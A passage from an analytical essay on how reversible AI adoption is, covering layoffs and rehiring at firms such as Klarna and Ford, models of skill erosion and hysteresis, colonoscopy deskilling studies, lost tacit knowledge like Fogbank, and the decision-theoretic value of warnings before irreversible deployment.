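Job cuts are more informative about dependence on AI, because they remove workers who could do the job without it. Employers cited AI as the main reason for almost 40 per cent of the job cuts they announced in May 2026, according to a count by the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas reported in People Matters' *Nearly 1 in 5 workers laid off due to AI are asked*. But announced cuts may not happen, and some managers may find it more comfortable to blame AI than weak sales. KSL's *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts wants*, an Associated Press report, says that some companies cut jobs to free money for investment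 in AI, and those cuts don't show that AI is already doing the work.

Investment is also ambiguous evidence of dependence. Heavy spending on data centres shows that investors expect demand, and it exposes lenders and suppliers to losses if that demand disappears, but it doesn't show that customers couldn't manage without the service. Many firms may also be holding back. Tewari cites surveys that found rapid but uneven adoption across sectors and business functions, and research by Gandhi and colleagues that found that firms more exposed to generative AI reduced investment after a widely used AI assistant appeared in late 2022.

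These figures support the claim that AI is widely used and that some firms are giving up their alternatives. A better measure of dependence would be how long an organisation needs to resume its essential work without AI, and how many people it still employs who can do that work. A hospital could test this by working without its AI system for one day every few months. Few organisations publish such measurements, so the closest evidence comes from companies that tried to return to their earlier ways of working.

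### Companies that hired people back

The Swedish payments company Klarna is the best-known case. It paused hiring for more than a year while it developed its AI, according to PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service*. Gizmodo reports that its workforce fell from 3,800 to 2,000, which its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, attributed to natural attrition. Gizmodo also reports the company's claim that its chatbot did the work of 700 customer service agents. In May 2025 Siemiatkowski acknowledged that focusing too much on cost had led to "lower quality", as Fortune (2025) reported, and Klarna began recruiting people for customer service again.

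Klarna had never stopped using human agents, however. Siemiatkowski hoped that the new recruits, who would work remotely, would eventually replace a few thousand outsourced agents already working for Klarna. Apart from these recruits, the company kept its policy of not replacing employees who left, and it continued to use AI for routine enquiries. The known drawback was poorer service, which the company did not quantify. The case shows that a firm can move some work back to people while many people are still doing that work.

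Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed course much faster. In July 2025 it announced that it would cut 45 call-centre jobs after introducing a voice bot. It had expected the bot to reduce calls by 2,000 a week, but calls increased and managers had to arrange overtime, according to The Market Online's *'Not redundant': CBA walks back AI-led job cuts after workload misfire* (2025). The bank dropped the cuts in August, after a union had taken the case to the national workplace tribunal, as *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts after Fair Work challenge* (2025) reports. It apologised and let the employees choose whether to stay, move to another job at the bank or leave, according to the Cootamundra Herald. Because only a month had passed, the bank could offer most of them their own jobs, whereas two years later it would have had to find and train replacements.

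Nobody knows how often companies rehire for jobs they cut because of AI. IBTimes UK's *Firms That Replaced Human Workers With AI Are Now Having to Rehire* describes a survey of 2,000 American hiring managers by the staffing firm Robert Half, in which 32 per cent said their organisation had removed a role or let someone go mainly because of AI or automation and had later hired for the same role. The workforce-planning company Orgvue also found that 32 per cent had rehired, but it counted only organisations that had dismissed workers because of AI. Both firms earn money by advising on staffing, and neither survey shows how much of the lost work came back. Companies may also keep quiet about rehiring, which would make it look rarer than it is.

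Returning workers may cost more than they did before. In a survey for SHL, which sells employment tests, almost half of American workers said they would want a significant pay rise before going back to an employer that had laid them off, and 43 per cent would want a written guarantee of job security. Another 6.6 per cent would refuse under any circumstances. People may settle for less when they get an actual offer, but the answers suggest that the threshold for rehiring workers is some way below the threshold for replacing them.

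Ford's experience shows that money alone may not quickly restore lost expertise. In June 2026 the carmaker said that it had hired or promoted about 350 veteran engineers because its AI quality-control tools had disappointed. Outlook Business' *Ford Calls Back Its 'Gray Beards' After Betting Too Much on AI* reports that the hiring took place over three years and that Ford had not preserved the knowledge of many experienced engineers before they left. The veterans now lead quality reviews, teach younger staff and help retrain the AI. Ford still uses AI and has added more than 100,000 AI-driven tests, according to Jacobs in *Ford learned the hard way that AI can't replace experienced engineers*.

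The evidence does not fully support the popular account that Ford dismissed 350 engineers and then begged them to return. The number includes promotions and people who had worked for suppliers, and Ford has not said that all of them lost their earlier jobs because of AI. Its quality problems also had other causes, such as disrupted supply chains and isolated teams, so nobody can say how much its reliance on AI contributed. But Ford could recruit from its suppliers only because they had employed people with the right experience. If the suppliers had relied on AI instead a few years earlier, Ford could not have found veteran engineers there by offering higher salaries.

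## Lost skills and lost institutional capacity

A firm that gives up AI needs people who can still do the work. If its staff stopped doing that work when it adopted AI, their skill has probably faded, and the firm must either wait while they relearn or hire people who never stopped. Ford could hire such people. Whether a whole industry could recover after years of reliance on AI depends on how quickly people relearn and on who is left to teach them.

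### Copying successful colleagues

Lambiotte (2026), in *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption*, models a population of workers who all do the same task, some with AI and some without. A worker without AI produces work worth their own skill, s, which lies between 0 (none) and 1 (expert). AI-assisted work is worth b, whoever does it. Skill changes according to

ds/dt = g(1 − s) for workers who do without AI

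ds/dt = −f·s for workers who use it

Here g is the speed of relearning and f is the speed of erosion. Every so often, each worker looks at a randomly chosen colleague. If the colleague works the other way, the worker may copy them, and is more likely to if the colleague's work is worth more. Workers see what the colleague earns but don't work out what they would earn after switching, so an AI user who copies a skilled colleague ends up with their own faded skill.

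The unit of time is the average interval between one worker's decisions. In the basic version, both speeds are 0.2, so a worker who has lost all skill and then stops using AI recovers to a skill level of 0.33 after two units and 0.63 after five.

Suppose everyone is an expert with a skill of 1. Someone who tries AI earns b, and AI use spreads only if b exceeds 1. The forward threshold is therefore 1, however fast skills fade.

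If everyone has used AI for so long that no skill remains, a worker who gives it up, whom Lambiotte calls a holdout, starts at zero skill among colleagues who all use AI. The holdout copies one of them about half the times they look, so holding out typically lasts about two time units, over which the holdout's skill averages only about 0.3. Some AI users copy the holdout, and they start from zero too. Like self-copying agents, holdouts spread if each converts more than one other worker on average before returning to AI, and die out if each converts fewer. By Lambiotte's formula, a holdout converts an average of about 0.57 others when b is 0.6 and about 1.3 when b is 0.2. The average is exactly one at b = 0.32, which is the return threshold.

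An AI system whose work is worth half as much as an expert's will keep all its users once everyone depends on it, although no population of experts would have adopted it. Without skill erosion, the thresholds for adopting and abandoning the system would both be 1, meaning that its work is worth as much as an expert's, and the change would be reversible.

Faster erosion of skills does not move the return threshold, because the holdout has already lost all their skill. Only the speed of relearning matters, and doubling it raises the threshold from 0.32 to 0.49. The speed of erosion does matter between the two thresholds, where the population could end up either way. With b at 0.6, the population tips into full reliance once about 71 per cent of workers use AI if skills erode half as fast as people relearn them. If skills erode twice as fast as people relearn them, 48 per cent is enough.

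These percentages assume that skills have had time to adjust to people's habits. Otherwise, the number of AI users and the average skill of workers are poor predictors of what will happen. Lambiotte simulated populations in which 70 per cent of workers used AI and average skill was 0.6. Some populations returned entirely to independent work and others ended with everyone using AI, depending on who held the skill. Skill held by people who worked without AI had about three times as much influence as the same amount held by AI users, whose skill kept fading.

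### A four-month price cut

Lambiotte also tested what happens when AI is unusually attractive for a while, for instance because a supplier sells it cheaply. Workers in a population with no AI users would have no AI user to copy, so he gave workers a 2 per cent chance at each decision of choosing one of the two ways of working at random. This moved the thresholds closer together, to about 0.48 and 0.82.

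Each run began with few AI users and b at 0.6. Lambiotte raised b to 1.2 for a time and then restored it to 0.6, using 20 runs of 10,000 workers for each duration. After a boost of 15 time units, every population went back to working mostly without AI. After 16 units, 30 per cent of the runs stayed at high AI use, and after 17 all of them did. These runs still had high AI use 400 units later, when the simulation stopped, although chance would eventually return some of them to low use.

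If people reconsider their use of AI about once a week, 15 to 17 time units is roughly four months. A supplier could then hold a sale for about four months, return to its old price and keep the new customers. In the cubic equation, a boost is still a safe overshoot at 15 weeks but too long at 17.

Lambiotte did not fit the model to data, so the four-month figure is not a forecast. It assumes that people lose most of an unused skill within five or six weeks, which is probably too fast for most professions. When he made erosion four times slower, the boost had to last about 37 units. With less random switching, the boost had to last about 24 units, and the line between safe and unsafe durations was less sharp.

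### When crowding removes the hysteresis

AI-assisted work may lose value as more people produce it. If every agency writes its advertisements with the same model, the advertisements start to look alike. Lambiotte represents this crowding by making AI-assisted work worth b − cx, where x is the share of workers who use AI and c is the strength of the effect. The first person to adopt AI faces no crowding, so the forward threshold stays at 1. The return threshold rises by c, because people who consider giving up AI compare their own unassisted work with AI-assisted work that crowding has made less valuable.

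The hysteresis disappears when c is large enough to raise the return threshold to 1. In the basic version, c must be at least 0.68. With c at 0.9, the share of users rises smoothly from nobody at b = 1 to everybody at b = 1.22, and it should fall back along the same path. If people relearned about five times as fast, a c of 0.3 would be enough to remove the hysteresis.

A loss of 0.68 is large, more than two-thirds of the value of an expert's work. A loss that size might happen in advertising or fiction, where being different is much of the value. It seems unlikely in accounting or medicine, because a correct diagnosis is just as useful when another hospital reaches the same one. Hysteresis also weakens if skilled people get more out of AI. When Lambiotte let the value of AI-assisted work rise with the user's skill, the gap between the thresholds shrank from 0.24 to 0.05 at the strongest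 setting he tried.

Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption*, independently built a similar model and also found that skill erosion can lock a population into widespread AI use. Because the two models largely share their assumptions, their agreement shows that the result follows from those assumptions, not that the assumptions are true.

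### Whether relearning needs surviving skill

Park, Kim and Han reached a much bleaker conclusion in *The enrichment paradox*. In their model, people's capability H, from 0 to 1, changes according to

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

D is the share of work that people hand over to AI, α is the speed of learning and β is the speed of forgetting. People hand over more when AI is better than they are and when others do the same. The important difference from Lambiotte's model is that H also appears in the learning term, so people with little skill learn slowly. The constant ε, set at 0.01, keeps learning from stopping when H is zero.

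Park and colleagues simulated 100 people for 200 steps at many levels of AI capability, with expert ability set to 1. Average human capability stayed above 0.8 as long as AI capability was below 0.80. It fell to 0.59 at an AI capability of 0.85 and to 0.16 at 0.90. The drop was steepest at about 0.85, which they call the critical threshold. With other parameter values, the threshold ranged from about 0.82 to 0.92. Chance plays a large part in this result, because without random variation a population of full experts stays expert until AI capability reaches 1. In the simulation, random shocks push individuals into losing their skills at lower levels of AI capability.

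The two models differ most in how people recover lost skill. The table shows how long people take to return to half of full skill after everyone stops using AI, if the learning speed is 0.05 per unit of time in both models.

| Skill at the start | Lambiotte's rule | Park and colleagues' rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 units | 92 units |
| 0.05 | 13 units | 55 units |
| 0.2 | 9 units | 27 units |

Whether any skill survives has little effect on the delay under Lambiotte's rule, but under the other rule a remaining skill level of 0.2 shortens it by more than two-thirds. If ε were zero, people who had lost all their skill would never recover it.

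Park and colleagues give inconsistent figures for this delay. They put the recovery from zero to one-half at about 2,000 units in one place and about 78 in another. Solving their equation gives 92. Recovery would take 1,000 units even if learning stayed at its slow initial rate, and in their equation learning speeds up as skill returns, so 2,000 is too high. Their claim that a society would need centuries to recover from a decade of delegation seems to depend on the larger figure. If a unit is a month, 2,000 units is 167 years, but 92 units is less than eight years.

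Which rule is more accurate depends on who has lost the skill. Lambiotte's rule is a fair approximation for one person, because people rarely lose a well-learned skill completely. In the 1880s the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus found that he could relearn a list of syllables faster than he had first learned it, even when he seemed to have forgotten it. A doctor who has lost a skill can also take a course, where the teacher's skill matters more than what the doctor remembers.

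A profession that has lost a skill entirely can't hire a teacher from outside. In Lambiotte's model, holdouts relearn just as quickly when nobody else has any skill, which assumes that teachers or very good textbooks have survived. Park and colleagues partly recognise the distinction by suggesting an ε of 0.25 for individuals and 0.01 for institutions. They recommend training programmes, documentation and apprenticeships to keep ε above about 0.10.

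### Weak calibration

The paper's data concern only the speeds of forgetting in its model, so they don't support the threshold of 0.85. The threshold would be alarming if they did. The paper divides an AI system's test scores by those of human experts, and on this measure GPT-4 reached 0.86 in March 2023 and every later AI system listed scored at least 0.94.

Even the estimated speeds of skill loss are doubtful. Park and colleagues took one observed decline from each of four fields and chose the value of β that reproduced it. For example, a 17 per cent decline over four sessions gives a β of 0.047 per session. They acknowledge that each fit can't fail, because it has one observation and one adjustable number. Two of the declines didn't measure lost skill. One came from a correlation between satellite navigation use and spatial memory, and the other treated the share of pilots who failed a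 task as the share of skill that pilots had lost.

Their larger test uses scores from PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds. The average mathematics score across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, fell from 500 in 2003 to 472 in 2022. They fitted the model to 102 scores from 15 countries, using internet adoption as a stand-in for delegation. With only three adjustable numbers, it matched the scores closely. But each round of PISA tests different children, so a falling score can't show that anyone forgot anything. Of the 28-point fall, 17 points came between 2018 and 2022, when the pandemic closed schools. A model can also fit such data well largely by reproducing lasting differences between countries. Above all, a slow decline in scores can't confirm a prediction of sudden collapse.

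### What doctors lost

The best-known evidence that AI erodes existing skill comes from colonoscopy. In this procedure, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres, each of whom had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI system that marks suspicious growths on the screen, and switched it on or off depending on the date. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the system was introduced.

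The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 colonoscopies before, and in 22.4 per cent of 648 afterwards. The true fall could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The average number of advanced adenomas, which are the most dangerous, hardly changed.

Heavier workloads may also have contributed to the fall. Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), points out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the AI arrived. Tired or hurried doctors might have missed more. Without a group of doctors who never used AI, the study can't separate these explanations. Sánchez reviewed studies of AI and clinical reasoning in *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) and concluded that they don't establish how large or lasting such harm is.

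A Norwegian trial came closer to measuring what happens after people stop using AI. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies at three clinics (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp (a growth of any type) of five millimetres or more.

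| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps with AI. After adjusting for differences between patients, neither group was measurably better or worse at the end than at the start. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the fall in the Polish doctors' unaided performance may be temporary, because those doctors were still using AI in other colonoscopies when researchers measured it.

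That is plausible, but the trial didn't test the doctors without AI during the middle phase, so it can't show whether their skill fell and recovered or never fell. The experienced doctors also found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may have relied on it too little to lose much skill. Three of the less experienced doctors performed fewer than 30 colonoscopies in the last phase.

AI may even help beginners learn. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI scored better on quality measures in their later colonoscopies. But the study was retrospective and included only six doctors.

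### Students and pilots

Experiments with students have a stronger design because researchers can randomly assign access to AI. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) summarises a trial by Bastani and colleagues with about 1,000 high-school students. Those given unrestricted access to GPT-4 did 48 per cent better in mathematics practice than students without it, but 17 per cent worse in a later exam that everyone took without AI. A version of the AI that gave hints and withheld answers largely prevented this harm, according to *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026).

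Brief use of an AI assistant may be enough to affect effort. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave people an AI assistant for a series of fraction problems and then removed it. These people solved fewer of the remaining problems, and skipped more of them, than people who had never had the assistant. In the first experiment, the researchers excluded people who couldn't do basic fractions, but people in the AI group could avoid exclusion by submitting the AI's answers. A second experiment addressed this flaw.

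*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a similar gap in logic puzzles. People who had asked an AI for help later solved 3.42 items a minute without it, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't asked. Participants in this study chose whether to ask, so weaker solvers may have asked more often.

These studies mostly show people failing to learn something new, and *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* cautions that they don't by themselves establish lasting loss of skill. It also cites an experiment that found neither harm nor benefit afterwards. The student trials are weak evidence about experienced accountants but much better evidence about trainees.

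Airline pilots have relied on automation for decades. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues had 16 pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots' ability to read the instruments and control the aircraft was mostly intact, even when they rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display. The failure rates of 38 to 44 per cent that Park and colleagues cite for pilots would correspond to six or seven of the 16. The pilots had not taken the same test earlier in their careers, so the study can't show how much skill they had lost. But it suggests that some skills survive disuse better than others, which a model with one number for skill can't represent.

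### Fewer trainees today, fewer experts later

Even if every working expert keeps their skill, an institution loses capacity when nobody replaces those who retire. Suppose a profession takes on ten trainees a year, who need ten years to become experts and then work for another thirty. It has 100 trainees and 300 experts. If AI takes over the simple work that trainees used to do, the profession may stop hiring them. If it does, the number of experts stays at 300 for the next ten years, because people already in training keep qualifying, and then falls by ten a year.

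If the profession starts hiring again after 15 years, the first new experts qualify in year 25, when 150 are left. At the old rate of hiring, the number doesn't return to 300 until year 55. If the profession waits 30 years, the last old expert retires just as the first new one qualifies. If it waits longer, it can't train anyone under an expert for the full ten years, however much it pays. Hiring more trainees would speed up the recovery, but experts have to teach them, and there are fewer experts every year. The learning term in *The enrichment paradox* describes this situation, in which recovery is slow because so little skill survives.

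Schools may fail to compensate for lost skills if they respond to AI by teaching skills that employers will need less. *Training for Obsolescence?* (Peterson, 2025) models a school that teaches more of whatever AI tutors teach well, without considering which skills AI will make less valuable at work. The two sets of skills may overlap. When 20 educators rated how much AI would help to teach each of 90 skills, the skills they rated highly also tended to rank high on an index of vulnerability to automation. This evidence is thin because a language model produced the index.

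Peterson treats the resulting mismatch as waste, and for wages it probably is. It might still help a country that is worried about losing the ability to work without AI, since students would go on learning the skills that AI had taken over. However, he also expects schools to neglect qualities such as persistence, which students build by struggling with difficult work and which trainees would need in order to relearn lost skills.

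### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

Some expert knowledge is tacit, meaning that people can use it but can't fully put it into words, as with riding a bicycle. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, the sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) draw on interviews with weapons designers to argue that designing a bomb takes judgement, which people acquire by working with experienced designers and seeing test results. If design work stopped and no new generation learned it, nuclear weapons would in a qualified sense be uninvented, and anyone who wanted them would have to reinvent them.

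Their historical evidence includes countries that already had information about a working design. Soviet spies obtained a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb in 1945, but the Soviet Union didn't test a copy until 1949. Much of that time went into producing the plutonium, so the delay isn't a clean measure of missing know-how. Reinventing the bomb would also be easier than inventing it was, because people would know that it works and have much better computers.

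The United States has since lost and rebuilt one piece of this knowledge. Until 1989, a government plant in Tennessee made a classified material for nuclear warheads, code-named Fogbank. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2009 that when the government needed more Fogbank in the 2000s to refurbish old warheads, it had kept few records of the process and almost all the experts had retired or left. Engineers built a new plant and reconstructed the method, but the material did not come out right. According to a later account by Los Alamos National Laboratory, the original process had depended on an impurity in one of the ingredients, and modern cleaning removed that impurity. The people who first made Fogbank hadn't known that it mattered.

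Better records would have helped with Fogbank, but they couldn't have included a fact that nobody knew. The setback caused a delay of about a year and cost about 69 million dollars. A rich government that urgently wanted the material could bear this, and its engineers knew exactly what they were trying to reproduce. A hospital trying to recover a way of working would have fewer resources and no finished sample to compare its results with.

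AI could make such recoveries easier. A system that gives hints can teach, and it can give a beginner access to a great deal of written knowledge. But people who return to the old way because AI has become unavailable or unsafe may have lost that help too. An old open-weight model would be useful in that case because nobody can withdraw it, though it couldn't supply know-how that was never in its training data.

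### Which skills to keep

Many lost skills don't need to be recovered. Few people can still multiply large numbers quickly by hand, but this hardly matters because calculators are cheap and widely available. Park and colleagues attribute the safety of calculators mainly to their narrow scope. They also extended their model to two skills, so that people could spend the time AI saved on one skill practising the other. Total capability rose slightly while AI was good at only one skill, but both skills collapsed once AI was good at both. Like the single-skill results, these come from the model's equations, not from observation.

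The skills most worth keeping are those people would need at short notice if AI failed, and those they need to notice that it has failed. For example, a doctor who can't find an adenoma without AI also can't tell when the AI has missed one.

### Practice, drills and their costs

The obvious remedy is regular work without AI. The US Federal Aviation Administration has recommended since 2013 that airlines encourage pilots to fly by hand when conditions allow. Park and colleagues simulated a rule requiring people to do a fixed share of their tasks without AI, with AI capability at 0.9. Requiring 20 per cent raised average human capability from 0.159 to 0.305, a 92 per cent increase that still left people with less than a third of full skill. Requiring 40 per cent left them with about half of full skill.

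The Polish colonoscopy study complicates the case for requiring unaided practice. After the AI arrived, the doctors still performed 648 of their 1,382 colonoscopies (47 per cent) without it, far more than most proposed rules would require. If the fall in detection was real deskilling, this much unaided practice didn't prevent it. The extra workload may have caused the fall instead, in which case the study provides little evidence about deskilling. Either way, the number of unaided tasks may matter less than how carefully people do them.

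Practising without AI can also harm the patients it is meant to protect. Budzyń and colleagues cite an analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the share of colonoscopies that found an adenoma by 8.1 percentage points. If a clinic that performs 1,000 colonoscopies a year reserved a fifth of them for unaided work, about 16 more patients a year would have an adenoma but leave with none found. Doctors could avoid this by practising on recorded examinations, as pilots practise in simulators. Unaided work by the experienced Norwegian doctors, who gained nothing from AI, might cause almost no harm.

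Lambiotte's results suggest spending at least part of the money on help for people who return to unaided work. Training that doubles the speed of relearning moves the return threshold a long way, whereas tools that keep users mentally involved do not move it. Such tools do slow the erosion of skill, and halving its speed lengthened the boost needed for lock-in from about 16 units to 21. His finding about who holds the skill also favours keeping a few people who always work without AI over giving everybody an occasional day without it. Those few could also teach the others, an advantage his model leaves out.

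Drills, in which an organisation switches off its AI without notice, serve partly as tests that reveal expired passwords and procedures that refer to closed departments. How often to hold them depends on how fast the skill fades, and estimates vary widely. The rates that Park and colleagues fitted imply that after a year of complete reliance on AI, doctors would lose about 65 per cent of their colonoscopy skill and pilots about 2 per cent of theirs. Neither number is very reliable, so an organisation would do better to start with frequent drills and space them out if performance holds up.

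The only dependable way to preserve a skill that few people use may be to keep doing the work on a small scale. Carpenters in Japan rebuild the shrine at Ise every 20 years, which gives each generation a chance to learn the craft from the one before. An industry could preserve an old way of working by making a few products that way each year. But the firm that did this would bear the whole cost, and its competitors could hire the people it had trained. Without a subsidy or a legal requirement, few firms are likely to do it.

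## What a warning is worth when a step cannot be undone

Drills and regular work without AI cost money every year, and organisations would need less of both if they could rely on a warning before trouble came. How much they can rely on a warning depends on what they could still do after receiving it.

The value of a warning is the best expected result with it minus the best expected result without it. An expected result is the average of the possible outcomes, weighted by their likelihood. *Uncertainty, Information, and Irreversible Investments* (Graham-Tomasi, 1985) uses this definition for information in general. A free warning can't have a negative value, because anyone who gains nothing from it can ignore it. Its value is zero if people would do the same thing whatever they learned.

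### The same system with and without a way back

Suppose a company can use an AI system for two periods. Normally the system yields a benefit of 10 in each, but there is a 20 per cent chance that it has a hidden fault that causes a loss of 100 in the second period instead. Between the two periods, the company may receive a perfect warning, which reveals whether the fault exists.

If the company can withdraw the system at no cost, it should use the system in the first period with or without a warning. Without a warning, it should then withdraw the system and keep the 10 it has earned, because a second period would bring 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100, or −12, on average. With a warning, it can continue only if the system is sound, so it expects 10 + 0.8 × 10, or 18, which makes the warning worth 8.

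Now suppose that the company can't withdraw the system once it is in use, but that outside testers will have checked it by the end of the first period whether or not the company deploys it. If the company deploys at once, it expects 10 − 12, or −2, and the testers' findings make no difference because it can't act on them. If it waits one period and then deploys only if the system is sound, it expects 8. Without the testers, it would do best never to deploy, which brings 0. The warning is again worth 8, but only if the company waits.

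The company that waits to see whether a warning comes gives up the first period's benefit of 10. It therefore expects 8, compared with 18 for the company that can withdraw. It gives up the 10 even when the system turns out to be sound, which happens four times in five.

The warning has no value if only deployment can reveal the fault and the company can't withdraw, because the company would learn of the fault too late to do anything about it. Its best choice is never to deploy, which brings 0 whether or not a warning would have followed.

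### When leaving is possible but expensive

Hysteresis falls between withdrawal that is free and withdrawal that is impossible. Suppose the company can pay to withdraw the system between the periods. The table gives the company's expected results at different prices, and the value of a perfect warning to a company that can still choose whether to deploy and to one that has already deployed.

| Price of withdrawing | Best result without warning | Best result with warning | Value before deploying | Value after deploying |
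|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 18 | 8 | 8 |
| 10 | 0 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| 30 | 0 | 12 | 12 | 14 |
| 50 | 0 | 8 | 8 | 10 |
| 100 | 0 | 8 | 8 | 0 |

A warning is worth most when withdrawal is moderately expensive. At a price of 0, the company can protect itself without a warning by withdrawing after the first period. At a price of 10, withdrawing as a precaution would use up everything it had earned, so it needs the warning to know whether withdrawal is necessary. Above 50, a company that expects a warning does better to wait for it before deploying than to deploy and pay to withdraw.

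The more it costs to leave, the less a company that has already deployed can save by leaving. If the price of leaving starts at zero and each month of use before the warning adds 5 to it, each month of delay lowers the expected result by 1, because there is a 20 per cent chance that the company will have to pay. After 20 months the price reaches 100, as much as the harm itself, so the warning is worthless and the step has gradually become irreversible for practical purposes.

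### Mistakes, silence and ignored alarms

Real tests make mistakes. Let m be the miss rate, which is the chance that a harmful system raises no alarm, and f the false-alarm rate, which is the chance that a sound system raises one. If the company can't withdraw the system, waits for the test and deploys only when there is no alarm, it expects

8(1 − f) − 20m

This is positive only if the miss rate m is below 0.4(1 − f), where f is the false-alarm rate. A test without false alarms can therefore miss up to 40 per cent of harmful systems before the absence of a warning is no longer a good enough reason to deploy. If the test also flags a quarter of sound systems, the limit is 30 per cent. With both rates at 10 per cent, the warning is worth 5.2. Each extra percentage point of misses lowers that value by 0.2 and each extra point of false alarms lowers it by 0.08, so the company should accept up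 to 2.5 extra points of false alarms to avoid one point of misses.

The company can tolerate worse tests if it can withdraw the system. Suppose there is a third period in which the system behaves as it did in the second. If the company misses the fault but can withdraw, it loses 100 once, notices, and stops, whereas it loses 100 twice if it can't withdraw. Relying on silence is therefore worthwhile when m is below 0.8(1 − f) if the company can withdraw, while the limit is still 0.4(1 − f) if it can't.

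A test's value also depends on whether the testers report clean results. Suppose a perfect test has a 50 per cent chance of finishing in time. If the testers always announce their result, the company deploys after a clean one and otherwise holds back, so the test is worth half of 8, or 4. If they report only problems, the company can't tell a clean result from an unfinished test. The effective miss rate is then 50 per cent, which is over the limit, so the test is worth nothing.

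An alarm that managers overrule has the same effect as one that never sounded. If the test is perfect but the company deploys anyway after half the alarms, waiting for the test yields 8 − 10, or −2. Tewari cites the management scholars Adner and Levinthal, who caution that a series of decisions is a genuine option only if the holder has a credible right to choose, a limited loss, and a real decision to make later. A laboratory that has promised investors a release date may not meet these conditions. A laboratory can also fail to recognise an alarm, as OpenAI did before the attack on Hugging Face, which has the same practical effect as a miss.

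### Quasi-option value

Economists first worked out how later information affects irreversible choices by studying roads and wilderness. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, examined the development of natural areas. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, used the example of a motorway around Paris that would destroy public forests. They found that planners who replace an uncertain future with its average choose irreversible projects too often, even if they are indifferent to risk.

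The planners' mistake is to overlook what they might learn. Fisher and Krutilla's *The Economic Theory of Nature Preservation* (1983) gives the example of a wild grass related to maize, which botanists had recently found in a remote part of Mexico that was due for development. The grass is a perennial, whereas farmers have to sow maize every year. A successful hybrid might save American farmers about four billion dollars a year, an estimate that Fisher and Krutilla call highly conjectural. If developers had cleared the area a few years earlier, nobody would have known there was anything to lose.

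Quasi-option value is the gain from keeping a choice open until people know more. In *Quasi-Option Value*, Fisher and Hanemann (1985) calculate it as the expected result of holding back when the later decision can use new information, minus the expected result of holding back when it can't. For the company that can't withdraw its system, this is 8 − 0 = 8, the same as the value of the warning. The two values differ when the chance of harm is lower.

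| Chance of harm | Deploy now | Hold back, no warning | Hold back, warning | Quasi-option value | Value of warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14.5 | 4.5 | 9.5 | 5 | 0 |
| 15% | 3.5 | 0 | 8.5 | 8.5 | 5 |
| 20% | −2 | 0 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

At a 15 per cent chance of harm, a company that ignores the coming warning compares 3.5 from deploying with 0 from waiting, and deploys. A company that takes the warning into account compares 3.5 with 8.5 and waits. Quasi-option value, which Fisher and Hanemann treat as an imaginary tax on the irreversible step, corrects the first company's calculation. Subtracting 8.5 from 3.5 gives −5, so that company would also wait. In this example, the prospect of a warning reverses the decision whenever the chance of harm is between 10 and about 18 per cent.

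At 5 per cent the quasi-option value is still positive, but the company should deploy at once because 14.5 is more than 9.5. Arrow and Fisher allowed for this from the start, explaining in a passage quoted by Fisher and Hanemann that irreversibility reduces the benefits of a step, "which are then balanced against costs in the usual way." The 5 in the table is the 5 per cent chance of harm multiplied by the loss of 100. Graham-Tomasi interprets the correction in the same way, as the average loss in cases where the decision-maker would reverse the step if possible. He prefers to call it the "quasi-option tax" and keep the older name for the change in net benefits.

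Quasi-option value is the value of a warning to somebody who has already committed to holding back. It is at least as large as the value of the same warning to somebody who is free to deploy. Fisher and Krutilla reach the same conclusion. *Information and the concept of option value* also distinguishes the two values, and notes that some results change when people can choose how far to go instead of all or nothing.

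The irreversibility effect is Henry's name for the tendency to commit less when one expects to learn more. Graham-Tomasi proves that it holds in a two-period model where each further piece of development adds less benefit than the last. According to *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, the effect is more widespread than economists had recognised but fails when people strongly resist giving up benefits in one period for greater benefits in another. *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect* (Rauchs and Willinger, 1996) reports a laboratory experiment that strongly supported the prediction that people who expect more information take a less irreversible position. The subjects made investment choices with modest stakes and no competitors, so the result is a poor guide to how AI companies behave.

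The effect also depends on having something to learn. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter of a guide to cost-benefit analysis, points out that delay gains nothing if nobody can resolve the ignorance, and that otherwise the size of the gain is an empirical question. In the example, the expected value of holding back stays at 0 if the company has no prospect of a warning.

### When only the step itself can teach

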